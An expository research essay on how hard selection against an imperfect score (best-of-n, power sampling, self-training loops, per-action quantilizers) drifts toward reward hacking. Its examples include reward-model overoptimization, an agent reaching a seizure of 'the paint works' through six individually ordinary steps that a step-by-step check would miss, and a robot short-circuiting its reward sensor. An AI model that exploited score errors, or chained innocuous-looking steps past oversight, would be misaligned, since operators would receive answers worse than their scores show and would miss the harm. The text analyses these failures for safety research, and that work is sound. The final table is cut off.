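For large n, the winning score grows very slowly, approaching √(2 ln n). Going from 1,000 samples to 10,000 adds about 0.6 standard deviations to the score and multiplies the worst-case harm by ten. Best-of-10 achieves 40% of the improvement of best-of-10,000, with a thousandth of the ratio bound. For an operator worried about unscored harm, the first few samples improve the score far more, relative to the harm they could add, than later samples do.

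### Light and heavy tails

A higher score is useful only if the answer is better. The score is V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if V and X are independent and normally distributed, the average gain in score from selection splits between them in proportion to their variances. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half of that gain is in true value, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3.

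The score overstates the winner's value because answers with errors that raise their scores are more likely to win. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But in this example the true value keeps rising with n, so the operator is no worse off, even though the answer is worth less than its score indicated.

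This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal errors are light-tailed. For a heavy-tailed example, suppose a reward model is exactly right on 999 answers in 1,000 and adds an error of at least 10 on the remaining one. The chance that this error exceeds x is (10/x)², so a quarter of such errors exceed 20 and one in a hundred exceeds 100. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, as before.

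| n | True value of winner, normal errors | True value of winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

The reward model with rare errors is better up to n = 100, because most runs contain none of these errors. With 1,000 samples, 63% of runs contain at least one, and in those runs an answer with an error almost always wins. With 10,000 samples, nearly every run contains several, and the average winning score is above 50. The winner is then usually the answer with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a random draw. The rare errors average only 0.02 in size per answer, against 0.8 for the normal errors, so a low average error doesn't mean that a score is safe to select on.

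Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for selection by a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value, heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than the one above, and heavier-tailed than the true values, the expected true value of the selected answers falls back to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

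Whether errors are independent of true values matters as much as their tails do. In a counterexample from the same work, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. A score of 8 or more could come from an exceptional answer, but a mediocre answer with a lucky error is billions of times more likely. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected answers levels off. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, although a direct calculation gives 1.) Stricter selection stops helping even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

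In these examples, hard selection at worst does no better than picking an answer at random. It does worse than random picking if large errors tend to fall on harmful answers, as they do for the car painter.

### When the true score starts to fall

Testing this with people would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n, using a smaller model to choose the winner and the gold model to measure its true quality.

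The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence in natural units, it followed

gold score = d·(α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it still fitted. For large n, d grows roughly as √(ln n), the same rate as the winning score in a normal distribution. The αd term can therefore be read as the ordinary gain from selection and the βd² term as the damage. Independent normal errors cannot produce the second term, so the errors must have been of some other kind.

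Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Gao and colleagues also trained models on the same scores by reinforcement learning, which needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both for the gold score to reach its peak and for it to decline from it. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

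Kwa and colleagues found little sign in two open reward models of the heavy tails that would explain the fall. They looked at the scores of 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts from a chat model, and ran a search for texts with extreme scores. Nearly all the results looked light-tailed. Producing the best text from the search 1% of the time would add 19 bits of KL divergence but raise the average score by only about 0.02. Their preferred explanation is that error and true value are not independent, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad. They measured the tails of whole scores rather than of errors, and could not search every text, so heavy-tailed errors remain possible.

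In a recent follow-up, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much selection a given amount of human feedback can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192. In their theory, which assumes that true values are normally distributed, M comparisons can support a gain of at most about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, however many samples the operator draws. The KL budget should therefore grow roughly as ln M, so for best-of-n, n should grow at most roughly in proportion to M.

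Their measurements agree with this slow growth. As M went from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score at any n rose roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that range. The exact form is less certain, because a curve based on ln M fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost equally well. Feedback thus has the same diminishing returns as sampling, so an operator who wants to select much harder without passing the peak needs many times more feedback.

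### Softer selection and a tuned n

The obvious remedy is to choose the n at which the true score peaks. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds this n using a set of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores. They support it with a theorem that the average true score changes direction at most once as n increases.

The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose an answer is good if its score ranks between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or between the 99.99th and 99.999th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n returns a good answer 71% of the time at n = 25, 9% at n = 1,000 and 70% at n = 25,000. We can guarantee a single turning point only if quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the score rank increases. That is plausible for many reward models, but an operator cannot assume it for answers rarer than any in the calibration set.

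The need for true scores is a more serious limitation. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a stronger but more expensive model. This works for average quality, but a disaster with a base probability of one in a million will probably not appear among 10,000 calibration answers. Choosing n = 1,000 based on those answers could raise the disaster's probability to nearly one in a thousand.

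Another remedy is to keep n the same but make the final choice partly random. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. A temperature sets how strongly it favors them. At a very high temperature, it picks evenly, which is the same as drawing once from the base distribution. At a very low temperature, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. Its ratio bound is at most n at any temperature because it always returns one of the n draws. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. Its ratio bound is the average number of draws, and it closely approximates the temperature sampler.

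The first test of these methods used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a reward model deliberately made wrong at the top of its range. When the reward model was wrong about the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n at its best temperature had a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, from about n = 50 onwards. The next test used small reward models trained on labels from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where the true score would otherwise have peaked and then fallen as n increased, a well-chosen temperature kept it at the peak. Where the reward model was wrong throughout, the best results came from a setting that ignored its scores.

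*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that comes closer to a quantilizer. The paper starts from a limit on the damage that errors in the score can do, which follows from applying Taylor's inequality to the score's squared error. Best-of-n can raise the average squared error to at most n times its value under the base distribution, so the typical error of the winner is at most √n times that of an ordinary answer. If scores run from 0 to 1 and are typically off by 0.01, the winner of best-of-100 is typically off by at most 0.1, but for best-of-10,000 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The paper proves that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate.

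Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each answer's base probability by

max(0, (score − λ)/β).

Here λ is a cutoff that the algorithm sets so that the probabilities add to 1, and β is a number that the operator chooses. Like a quantilizer, the algorithm never returns answers that score below the cutoff, but above it the weight rises steadily with the score instead of being constant. Since scores have a maximum, R, no answer can become more than about R/β times as likely, however many samples the algorithm draws. Extra samples only help it follow the rule more accurately. In best-of-n, by contrast, n sets both the amount of computation and the selection pressure.

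Huang and colleagues compared the two methods at 8,192 samples, using the small model Phi-3-Mini to answer three sets of questions: school mathematics, harder mathematics, and a mixture of mathematics and chemistry. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on the school mathematics by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while the new method left it about the same. With the strongest, both raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. The new method was ahead in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues used the best value of β for each task but did not tune n. On the school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy at smaller n, then lost the gain as n grew.

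A fixed cap of R/β restores mildness in Taylor's sense, but tuning n for average quality does not. The cap applies only to a single run of the algorithm, so a user who runs it 100 times and keeps the highest-scoring answer raises the ratio bound a hundredfold.

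## Reapplying a temperature-limited sampler to its own output

Applying best-of-10 again to its own winners, with the same score, gives the best of 100. Repeating a temperature-limited sampler also strengthens its optimization, if each round starts from the distribution the previous round produced. Ten rounds can act almost like a maximizer even when one round is so mild that an operator would hardly notice its effect.

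### Inverse temperatures add

Write β for the inverse temperature, 1/T. By the temperature formula, one round changes the base distribution B into

P₁(a) = B(a) · exp(β·score(a)) / Z₁,

where Z₁ is the rescaling constant. If the next round uses P₁ as its base distribution, it multiplies each probability by the same exponential again. Dividing by a constant doesn't change how the options compare with one another, so after k rounds

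P_k(a) = B(a) · exp(kβ·score(a)) / Z_k.

Running k rounds at inverse temperature β is equivalent to running one round at kβ, which lowers the temperature from T to T/k. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for training language models against a verifier.

The table follows three options with scores of 0, 1 and 2 through repeated rounds at β = 1.

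| Rounds | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | KL divergence from the original base (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 60.4% | 12.3% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.6% | 6.0 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.9 |

One round raises the top option's probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, so an operator who tested only one round might reasonably call the sampler mild. After five rounds, the probability is 59%. The car painter's temperature sampler gets worse sooner because its scores are further apart. The probability of seizing the paint works is 12.9% after one round and 38% after two.

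*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that, as β increases, the KL divergence from the base grows at a rate of β times the variance of the score. Variance is never negative, so another round cannot bring the distribution back towards the base. In the table, the growth is slow at first, when nearly every draw scores 0, and again at the end, when nearly every draw scores 2.

The addition rule assumes that each round receives the whole previous distribution, but a program usually has only a pool of samples. If it draws 500 options from the original base and repeatedly reweights them, there is a 61% chance that the pool never contained the top option, in which case the later rounds converge on the option that scores 1. Shu and colleagues likewise point out that training for more passes over a fixed set of stored answers cannot recover an answer the model never produced.

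The base model also has to change between rounds. If reinforcement learning measures its KL penalty from one fixed model, longer training only brings the system closer to a single solution at a single temperature. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) contrasts this with making each round's model the reference for the next, which lets small steps add up and carry the model away from where it began. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns of the same drift in diffusion models.

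One response is to flatten the distribution between rounds. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) does this for a controller that has to keep varying its inputs in order to learn. The variation would die out if each policy served directly as the next reference, so the method first raises the policy's probabilities to a power and rescales them. With a power of ½ in the three-option example, the total inverse temperature can never exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. But the flattening also halves the exponent on the original base distribution every round, which gradually removes the protection that a low base probability gave. The top option ends up with 87% of the probability, against 3.2% for a sampler at β = 2 that still uses the original base.

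### Running a chain for longer

Repetition doesn't always lower the temperature. Metropolis sampling is a standard way to draw from a temperature distribution without computing Z. It keeps one current option and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a candidate from the base distribution.
2. If the candidate scores at least as high as the current option, move to it.
3. If it scores lower by an amount d, move to it with probability exp(−βd). Otherwise stay, and count the current option as visited once more.

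Over a long run, the share of visits to each option approaches B(a)·exp(β·score(a))/Z, which is also the result of one round. In the example, the chain draws the top option about once in 1,000 steps and always accepts it. It then stays there for about six steps on average, because most candidates score 0 and it accepts those only 13.5% of the time. The top option therefore gets about 0.6% of visits, whether the chain runs for ten thousand steps or ten billion. The exponents don't add up across steps because each step depends only on the current option.

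Keeping the best option seen changes the result. Successive visits are often to the same option, so the chance of finding the top option depends on the number of effectively independent draws. Each such draw has a 0.0063 probability of being the top option, so after 500 of them the chain has found it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0063)^500, or about 96%.

If the program returns the best option its chain has visited, the temperature has no influence on the result. A candidate that beats everything seen so far also beats the current option, so the chain always accepts it, and the best option visited is the best one drawn. Apart from its starting point, an n-step chain used this way is best-of-n sampling from the base distribution. In this example, reaching the 96% takes about 3,150 steps, the same number as with plain draws. A program that returns the chain's current option after a long run optimizes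 only as strongly as its temperature allows, but the ratio bound for one that returns the best option so far rises with every step.

### Cooling on a schedule

Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues at IBM proposed simulated annealing, which runs the same kind of chain but lowers the temperature as it goes. This deliberately gives up mildness, because the method is meant to finish at the best option.

Cooling too fast can leave the chain stuck, because its candidates are usually small changes to the current option. Suppose the chain can get from the option that scores 1 to the option that scores 2 only through the one that scores 0. It then has to accept a drop of 1, which happens with probability exp(−1/T) each time that move is proposed. If T falls too quickly, the chain may never make the move.

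Bruce Hajek proved the exact condition in 1988. For every option that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, find the smallest drop the chain must accept on its way to something better, and let d be the largest of these drops. Provided that the temperature falls steadily to zero and the chain can reach every option and retrace its moves, the probability of being at a best option approaches 1 exactly when

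Σ exp(−d/T_t) = ∞,

where T_t is the temperature at step t. For the schedule T_t = c/ln(t + 1), each term is (t + 1)^(−d/c), and the sum is infinite exactly when c is at least d. The chain must, in effect, never run out of chances to escape.

Such a schedule is very slow. With c = d = 1, reaching a temperature of 0.1 takes about 22,000 steps, and reaching 0.05 takes about 485 million. Most users cool faster and accept that the chain may stop at an option that is good but not the best.

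### Sampling from a power of the model's own distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied these ideas to language models without any outside score. They raise the model's probability p(x) for each complete text to a power α and rescale:

P(x) ∝ p(x)^α.

p^α equals p·exp((α − 1)·ln p), which is the temperature formula with the model's own log-probability as the score and β = α − 1. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) uses the same identity to turn power sampling into a training objective.

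With this score, selection favours options that were already common. At α = 4, the value Karan and Du mostly use, the most common of the three options would go from 90% to more than 99.9%, and the rare one would almost never be chosen. A car painter that used power sampling would become less likely to seize the paint works. Reapplication sharpens the distribution faster if each round uses the log-probability under the previous round's distribution as its score. The powers then multiply, so three rounds at α = 4 give p^64. If the score stays at the original model's log-probability, the inverse temperatures add as before and three rounds give p^10.

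Lowering the temperature in a language model usually means sharpening each choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). Karan and Du show that this gives a different distribution from power sampling, which sharpens the probabilities of whole texts. In a version of their example, a model writes "ab" with probability 0.44, "ba" with 0.28 and "bb" with 0.28. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probability of each text. The weight for starting with a is then 0.44² = 0.194, and for b it is 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, so a has a 55% chance. Token-by-token sharpening adds the continuations up before squaring, so the weight for b is 0.56² = 0.314 and a has only a 38% chance. Compared with power sampling, it favors openings with many mediocre continuations over openings with a single strong one. Karan and Du suggest that this matters for reasoning, where one plausible but wrong step can spoil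 everything after it.

Nobody can compute the rescaling constant over all possible texts, so the method uses a Metropolis chain. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It accepts or rejects the rewrite by comparing p^α for the old and new texts, with a correction for how likely the rewriting was to produce each. After ten attempts it moves to the next block. On the paper's mathematics problems, this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

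The table gives the reported single-try accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. The comparison is with the same model after training on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature, token by token | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
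| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beats it on code. But on MATH500, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. The largest lead over reinforcement learning was on HumanEval with the model Phi-3.5-mini, where power sampling scored 73.2% against 13.4%. The trained model was a weak comparison, however, because training on mathematics had lowered its score from 21.3%. Karan and Du also report that power sampling keeps its outputs varied. Given many attempts, it solved as many MATH500 problems as the base model, while the trained model levelled off lower.

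### Later tests of power sampling

The method has been less effective on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Karan and Du's sampler on three other base models. On MATH-500, it scored 2.35 to 3.5 points above a baseline that already used a temperature of 0.6, but about 10 points below the reinforcement-trained versions. On AIME, a set of much harder competition problems, it gave no consistent gain. The share of AIME answers with no final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition.

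Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differed. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on AIME. Using the base model's top choice at such positions instead, after the same opening word, recovered only about half. So for this pair of models, much of the gain came from a few choices that sharpening alone would not have made.

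Talwar and colleagues question whether the samplers reach the power distribution. As α rises, Karan and Du's chain accepts almost only rewrites that are more likely than the current text, and then it stops changing. The chain is meant to sample at a fixed temperature, but over a realistic number of steps it behaves much like a program that keeps the most likely text it has found. The same happens with *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster method that grows many texts in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. In one run that Talwar and colleagues examined, the 64 final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them.

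If that is right, openly selecting the likeliest texts should work about as well as power sampling, and it nearly does when the selection happens during the writing and not only at the end. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that picking the likeliest of 32 complete answers was consistently weaker than power sampling. Talwar and colleagues found a similar gap with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, where picking the likeliest of 16 complete answers scored 62.6% against 70.6% for Power-SMC. When they instead kept the four likeliest partial answers every 64 tokens and copied them, the score rose to 70.0%.

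They then trained models to match the power distribution directly. At α = 4, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 78.4% on MATH500, the best result of any method for that model, but it did worse than Power-SMC on Phi-3.5-mini. The base version of Qwen collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short texts tend to have higher probabilities. The imperfect samplers had avoided this problem because they did not match the power distribution accurately. Over many tries, the trained model also solved fewer problems at α = 4 than at lower values, although mild sharpening at α = 1.5 increased the number. The variety that Karan and Du observed may therefore depend partly on how far their chain is from converging.

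Power sampling can also lower accuracy when it is one stage of a larger procedure. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) used it to draw solutions for majority voting, which returns the most common answer among them. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. For example, suppose three different solutions that reach the correct answer each have a probability of 0.2, and one wrong solution has 0.4. With many samples, the correct answer wins with about 60% of the votes. After sharpening with α = 4, the wrong solution has 84% of the probability, so the wrong answer wins.

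Yang and colleagues also found that the same α changes the output distribution far more on some problems than on others. For α near 1, the KL divergence is roughly (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the log-probability, and that variance differs widely between problems.

### Training on one's own filtered samples

When developers repeatedly train a model on a selection of its own answers, they reapply a sampler once per training round. This is often called expert iteration, and methods such as STaR and ReST work roughly this way. Each round starts from the previous round's output distribution, unlike a step of a Metropolis chain.

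With a fixed pass/fail test and perfect training, only the first round changes the model, because every answer it writes afterwards passes. Real training is imperfect, so later rounds bring the model closer to writing only passing answers. If the test's verdicts vary and an answer passes with probability v, then k rounds multiply its weight by v^k. Over ten rounds, an answer that always passes gains a factor of 1,024 over one that passes half the time. This is the addition rule with ln v as the score, and it favours a wrong answer that always passes over a right one that sometimes fails.

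Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied the case where people select the outputs. Users of an image generator typically see four images and keep one, and the kept images end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach and colleagues assume that a user picks each image with probability proportional to exp(reward), where the reward represents how much people like it. If users chose from a very large number of images, each round would multiply the distribution by exp(reward), so t rounds would equal one round at inverse temperature t. With four images, one round can make an image at most four times as likely, and ten rounds can make it at most about a million times as likely.

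The differences in reward between the model's images provably shrink to zero, and the model converges on the best images the first model could produce. It does not improve beyond those images, so this is strong optimization only in the sense of concentrating on what the base model already contains. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that if some of the selection works against users' preferences, the expected reward may rise and fall instead of approaching its maximum.

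Adding original data to every round limits the drift, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence then stays bounded. The bound can still allow a large shift. If half of each round's training data in the three-option example comes from the original distribution, the top option settles at about 40%, compared with nearly 100% without the original data. That is well short of maximization, but the option is still 400 times as likely as at the start.

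Experiments show the loss of variety more clearly than the rise in score. In *Break Step* (2026), small language models continued 4,200 prompts in each generation, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on those. The range of vocabulary and phrasing shrank at very different speeds across models, fastest in ones such as StableLM-3B and slowest in SmolLM2-1.7B. The filter may not be the only cause, because these loops also reused the same random seed.

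*Search-E1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions using a search tool, and includes rounds of training on the model's own output. During the second of these rounds, the variety among five attempts at each question fell throughout, and faster towards the end. Coverage of the reference answers first rose to 0.71 because single attempts were becoming more reliable, then fell to 0.68 as the attempts became too alike. Search-E1 uses the model's average uncertainty about the next token to decide when to stop such a round and return to exploration. This limits how far one round can narrow the model, but unless exploration restores the lost variety, the next round starts from the narrower distribution.

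## A quantilizer that acts many times in a row

The loops described so far apply several rounds of selection to one output. An agent that trades shares or runs a laboratory instead makes a long series of choices, and its earlier choices affect the situations it faces later. A designer can quantilize each action separately, or quantilize once over whole policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. At the same q, quantilizing each action can produce far stronger optimization than quantilizing over policies.

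### One bound per action or one for the whole policy

Write B(a | h) for the base probability of action a after history h, which is everything the agent has done and seen so far. An agent that quantilizes every action obeys the ratio bound at each step:

Q(a | h) ≤ B(a | h)/q.

The probability of a whole course of events is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the world's responses. The world responds to a given action in the same way whoever took it, so those factors are equal on both sides. Multiplying over k actions gives

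Q(course of events) ≤ B(course of events)/q^k.

An agent that quantilizes whole policies ranks them by expected total score, draws one from the top fraction q, and follows it to the end. No policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. The probability of a course of events is a sum over the policies that can lead to it, so it also rises by a factor of at most 1/q, however many actions the course of events contains.

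Suppose that seizing the paint works requires six specific steps, such as hiring a van and copying a key, and that an ordinary car painter takes each step with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

| Agent | Ratio bound | Chance of all six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Whole policy, q = 0.1 | 10 | at most 1 in 100,000 |
| Every action, q = 0.5 | 64 | at most 1 in 15,625 |
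| Every action, q = 0.1 | 1,000,000 | can be certain |

The agent in the last row seizes the works every time if each of the six steps is the highest-scoring option open at that point. Each step then makes up the whole top tenth, so the agent always takes it. The agent applies 3.32 bits of selection at each step and 19.9 bits in total, which is enough to pick out one course of events in a million. An operator who checked any single step would see only an action that one painter in ten takes.

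Whether all six steps score highest depends on what the agent assumes it will do later. Suppose the seizure is worth 10 points more than any other ending. If the agent assumes it will keep quantilizing, the sixth step is worth the full 10 points. So is the fifth, since the sixth is then certain to follow, and so on back to the first. If the agent instead assumes that ordinary behaviour will follow, the first step adds only 10 × 0.1^5, or 0.0001 points. Most differences between ordinary options would outweigh that, so the agent would usually take the first step only if it scored well for some other reason. But a quantilizer uses only the ranking of its options, so if they are otherwise tied, even 0.0001 points ranks the dangerous step first.

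### A hundred good actions are not one good policy

Even without a planned catastrophe, moderate choices add up to extreme behaviour. Suppose an agent's total score is the sum of its scores on 100 actions, and that under the base distribution these scores are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An action at the 99th percentile scores 2.33, so 100 of them total 233. If the agent instead draws all 100 actions from the base distribution, the total has a standard deviation of only 10. A run at the 99th percentile then totals 23.3, and fewer than one run in 10^119 would reach 233. An agent that always takes the 99th-percentile action therefore soon ends up in situations that the base distribution gives almost no information about.

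Moderation at every step may still help. Curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI is far outside ordinary human behaviour, so an agent that keeps to ordinary sequences of actions will not manage it. An agent that departs from them through many moderate steps might behave better than one that departs in a single leap, but the quantilizer's proof does not support this hope.

The whole-policy bound limits achievements as strictly as it limits disasters. If a useful discovery needs six steps that each have a base probability of 0.1, a whole-policy quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it at most one time in 100,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* likewise argues that, in quantilizers built from language models, selection makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. Sampling 1/q answers to gain log2(1/q) bits also takes a lot of computation, which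 the post suggests would probably be better spent on a larger model. One reply to the post is that a lightly filtered model should be compared with systems that do not start from human-like behaviour at all, and may look safe next to them.

A designer might try to keep the ratio bound at 10 by quantilizing every action very gently. For 100 actions, this means keeping the top 97.7% at each step, since 0.977^100 is about 0.1. In the example with normal scores, that raises the average total by 5.5 points. Quantilizing the whole run at q = 0.1 raises it by 17.5 with the same ratio bound, because it can select a good run that includes a mediocre action. But the agent then has to predict how complete runs will turn out before it acts, whereas an agent that quantilizes each action can use a rough ranking of the next few moves.

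### When costs do not compound

Harm from repeated quantilizing grows only in proportion to 1/q if each step's harm depends on that step alone and earlier actions don't change the situation in which the agent chooses. Taylor's bound then holds for each step separately, and therefore for the total. If each of the painter's six steps did one unit of damage by itself, the base distribution would do 0.6 units on average, and an agent that quantilizes every action at q = 0.1 would do at most 6. The agent is still up to a million times as likely as the base distribution to complete the full sequence, but completing it adds no harm beyond that of the individual steps.

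Suppose the six steps lead to a room in which every action does damage. The total harm is still a sum over steps, but the agent may spend its time in a room that ordinary painters almost never enter. A usable bound therefore needs a stronger assumption about the base distribution. If an action drawn from it does at most ε expected harm in every situation the agent might reach, then k quantilized actions do at most kε/q expected harm in total.

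Actions that are harmless individually can also form a harmful pattern. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base distribution. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. Even if the agent's trades spelled out a dangerous program, no single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the coin flip. If harm added up trade by trade, the agent would therefore be at most twice as harmful as flipping coins. The example counts against that assumption more than against quantilizing each action, because an agent that ranked each trade by that trade's profit would write the program only by an absurd coincidence. The analysis still lacks a condition on harm that permits this agent and rules out the one that writes the program.

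*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completes a framework called quantilal control, in which an agent's choices do change its later situations. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. The framework adds an unknown, nonnegative penalty for each state, and the base policy incurs penalties at an average rate of at most 1. Later rewards and penalties count for less.

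The quantilal policy is the one with the best guaranteed result over all such penalties. Let Z_P(s) be the share of its time, discounted in the same way, that a policy P spends in state s, and Z_B(s) the base policy's share. The worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state where the agent has increased its share by the largest factor. The agent therefore maximizes

average reward − η · (largest value of Z_P(s)/Z_B(s)),

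where a larger η makes it more cautious. This is a ratio bound on time spent in states instead of on actions or sequences. The resulting policy is generally not a draw from a top fraction of anything, because an agent cannot divide its time among states in any way it likes.

With ordinary geometric discounting, an agent can follow a quantilal policy knowing only its current state, as a maximizer can, but unlike a maximizer it generally has to randomize. If the base policy also depends only on the current state, the guaranteed value converges as the agent becomes more patient. An algorithm can find a quantilal policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and Kosoy shows that an exact one can also be found in polynomial time. Planning a long series of mild actions is therefore not fundamentally harder than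 planning to maximize.

How much protection this gives depends on what the states record. If each state includes a count of how many of the six steps the painter has taken, "all six done" is a state. A policy that keeps every ratio below 10 can spend at most ten times as much of its time in that state as the base policy does, which is the same as the whole-policy protection. If the states record only where the painter is standing, no penalty can depend on whether all six steps are done, and the guarantee does not cover the catastrophe. Adding memory to the states fixes this for a short list of suspect steps, but a full record for the trading agent would need 2^1,000,000 states. The framework also assumes that the designer knows the whole process in advance, which is rarely true outside games and small control problems.

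### Agents that draw once and stick to it

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), describes an agent that chooses its final state at random instead of randomizing each move. The paper addresses corrupt states, where the agent observes a higher reward than it really earns, as when a robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

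Suppose that a fraction f of states are corrupt and worth nothing, and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states truly earn δ or more. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most f/(1 − δ), so its average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which gives (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent earns at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward may earn almost nothing under the same conditions.

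Randomizing over actions does not have this effect. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that favours actions with higher observed reward but adds some randomness, as a temperature sampler does, spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. Their agent instead chooses randomly between the two states, each with probability ½.

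The same problem arises when an agent chooses among whole policies, as most agents must because they can't earn a high reward by standing still. Drawing at random from the high-reward policies may not help, since a thousand of them may be different routes to the same corrupt state, such as the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore assign policies to separate groups of states that supply their reward, and choose each policy with a probability proportional to the size of its group. This favors policies that draw reward from many states, since it is unlikely that most of those states are corrupt. They describe this version as unsuitable for practical use because the agent must first estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state. Their bound also weakens when the agent must spend much of its time travelling between rewards.

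They tested the simple agent on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row gives the expected true reward from picking one of the rewarding tiles uniformly at random.

| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
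| Q-learning (a standard maximizing method) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax (random moves that favour high reward) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
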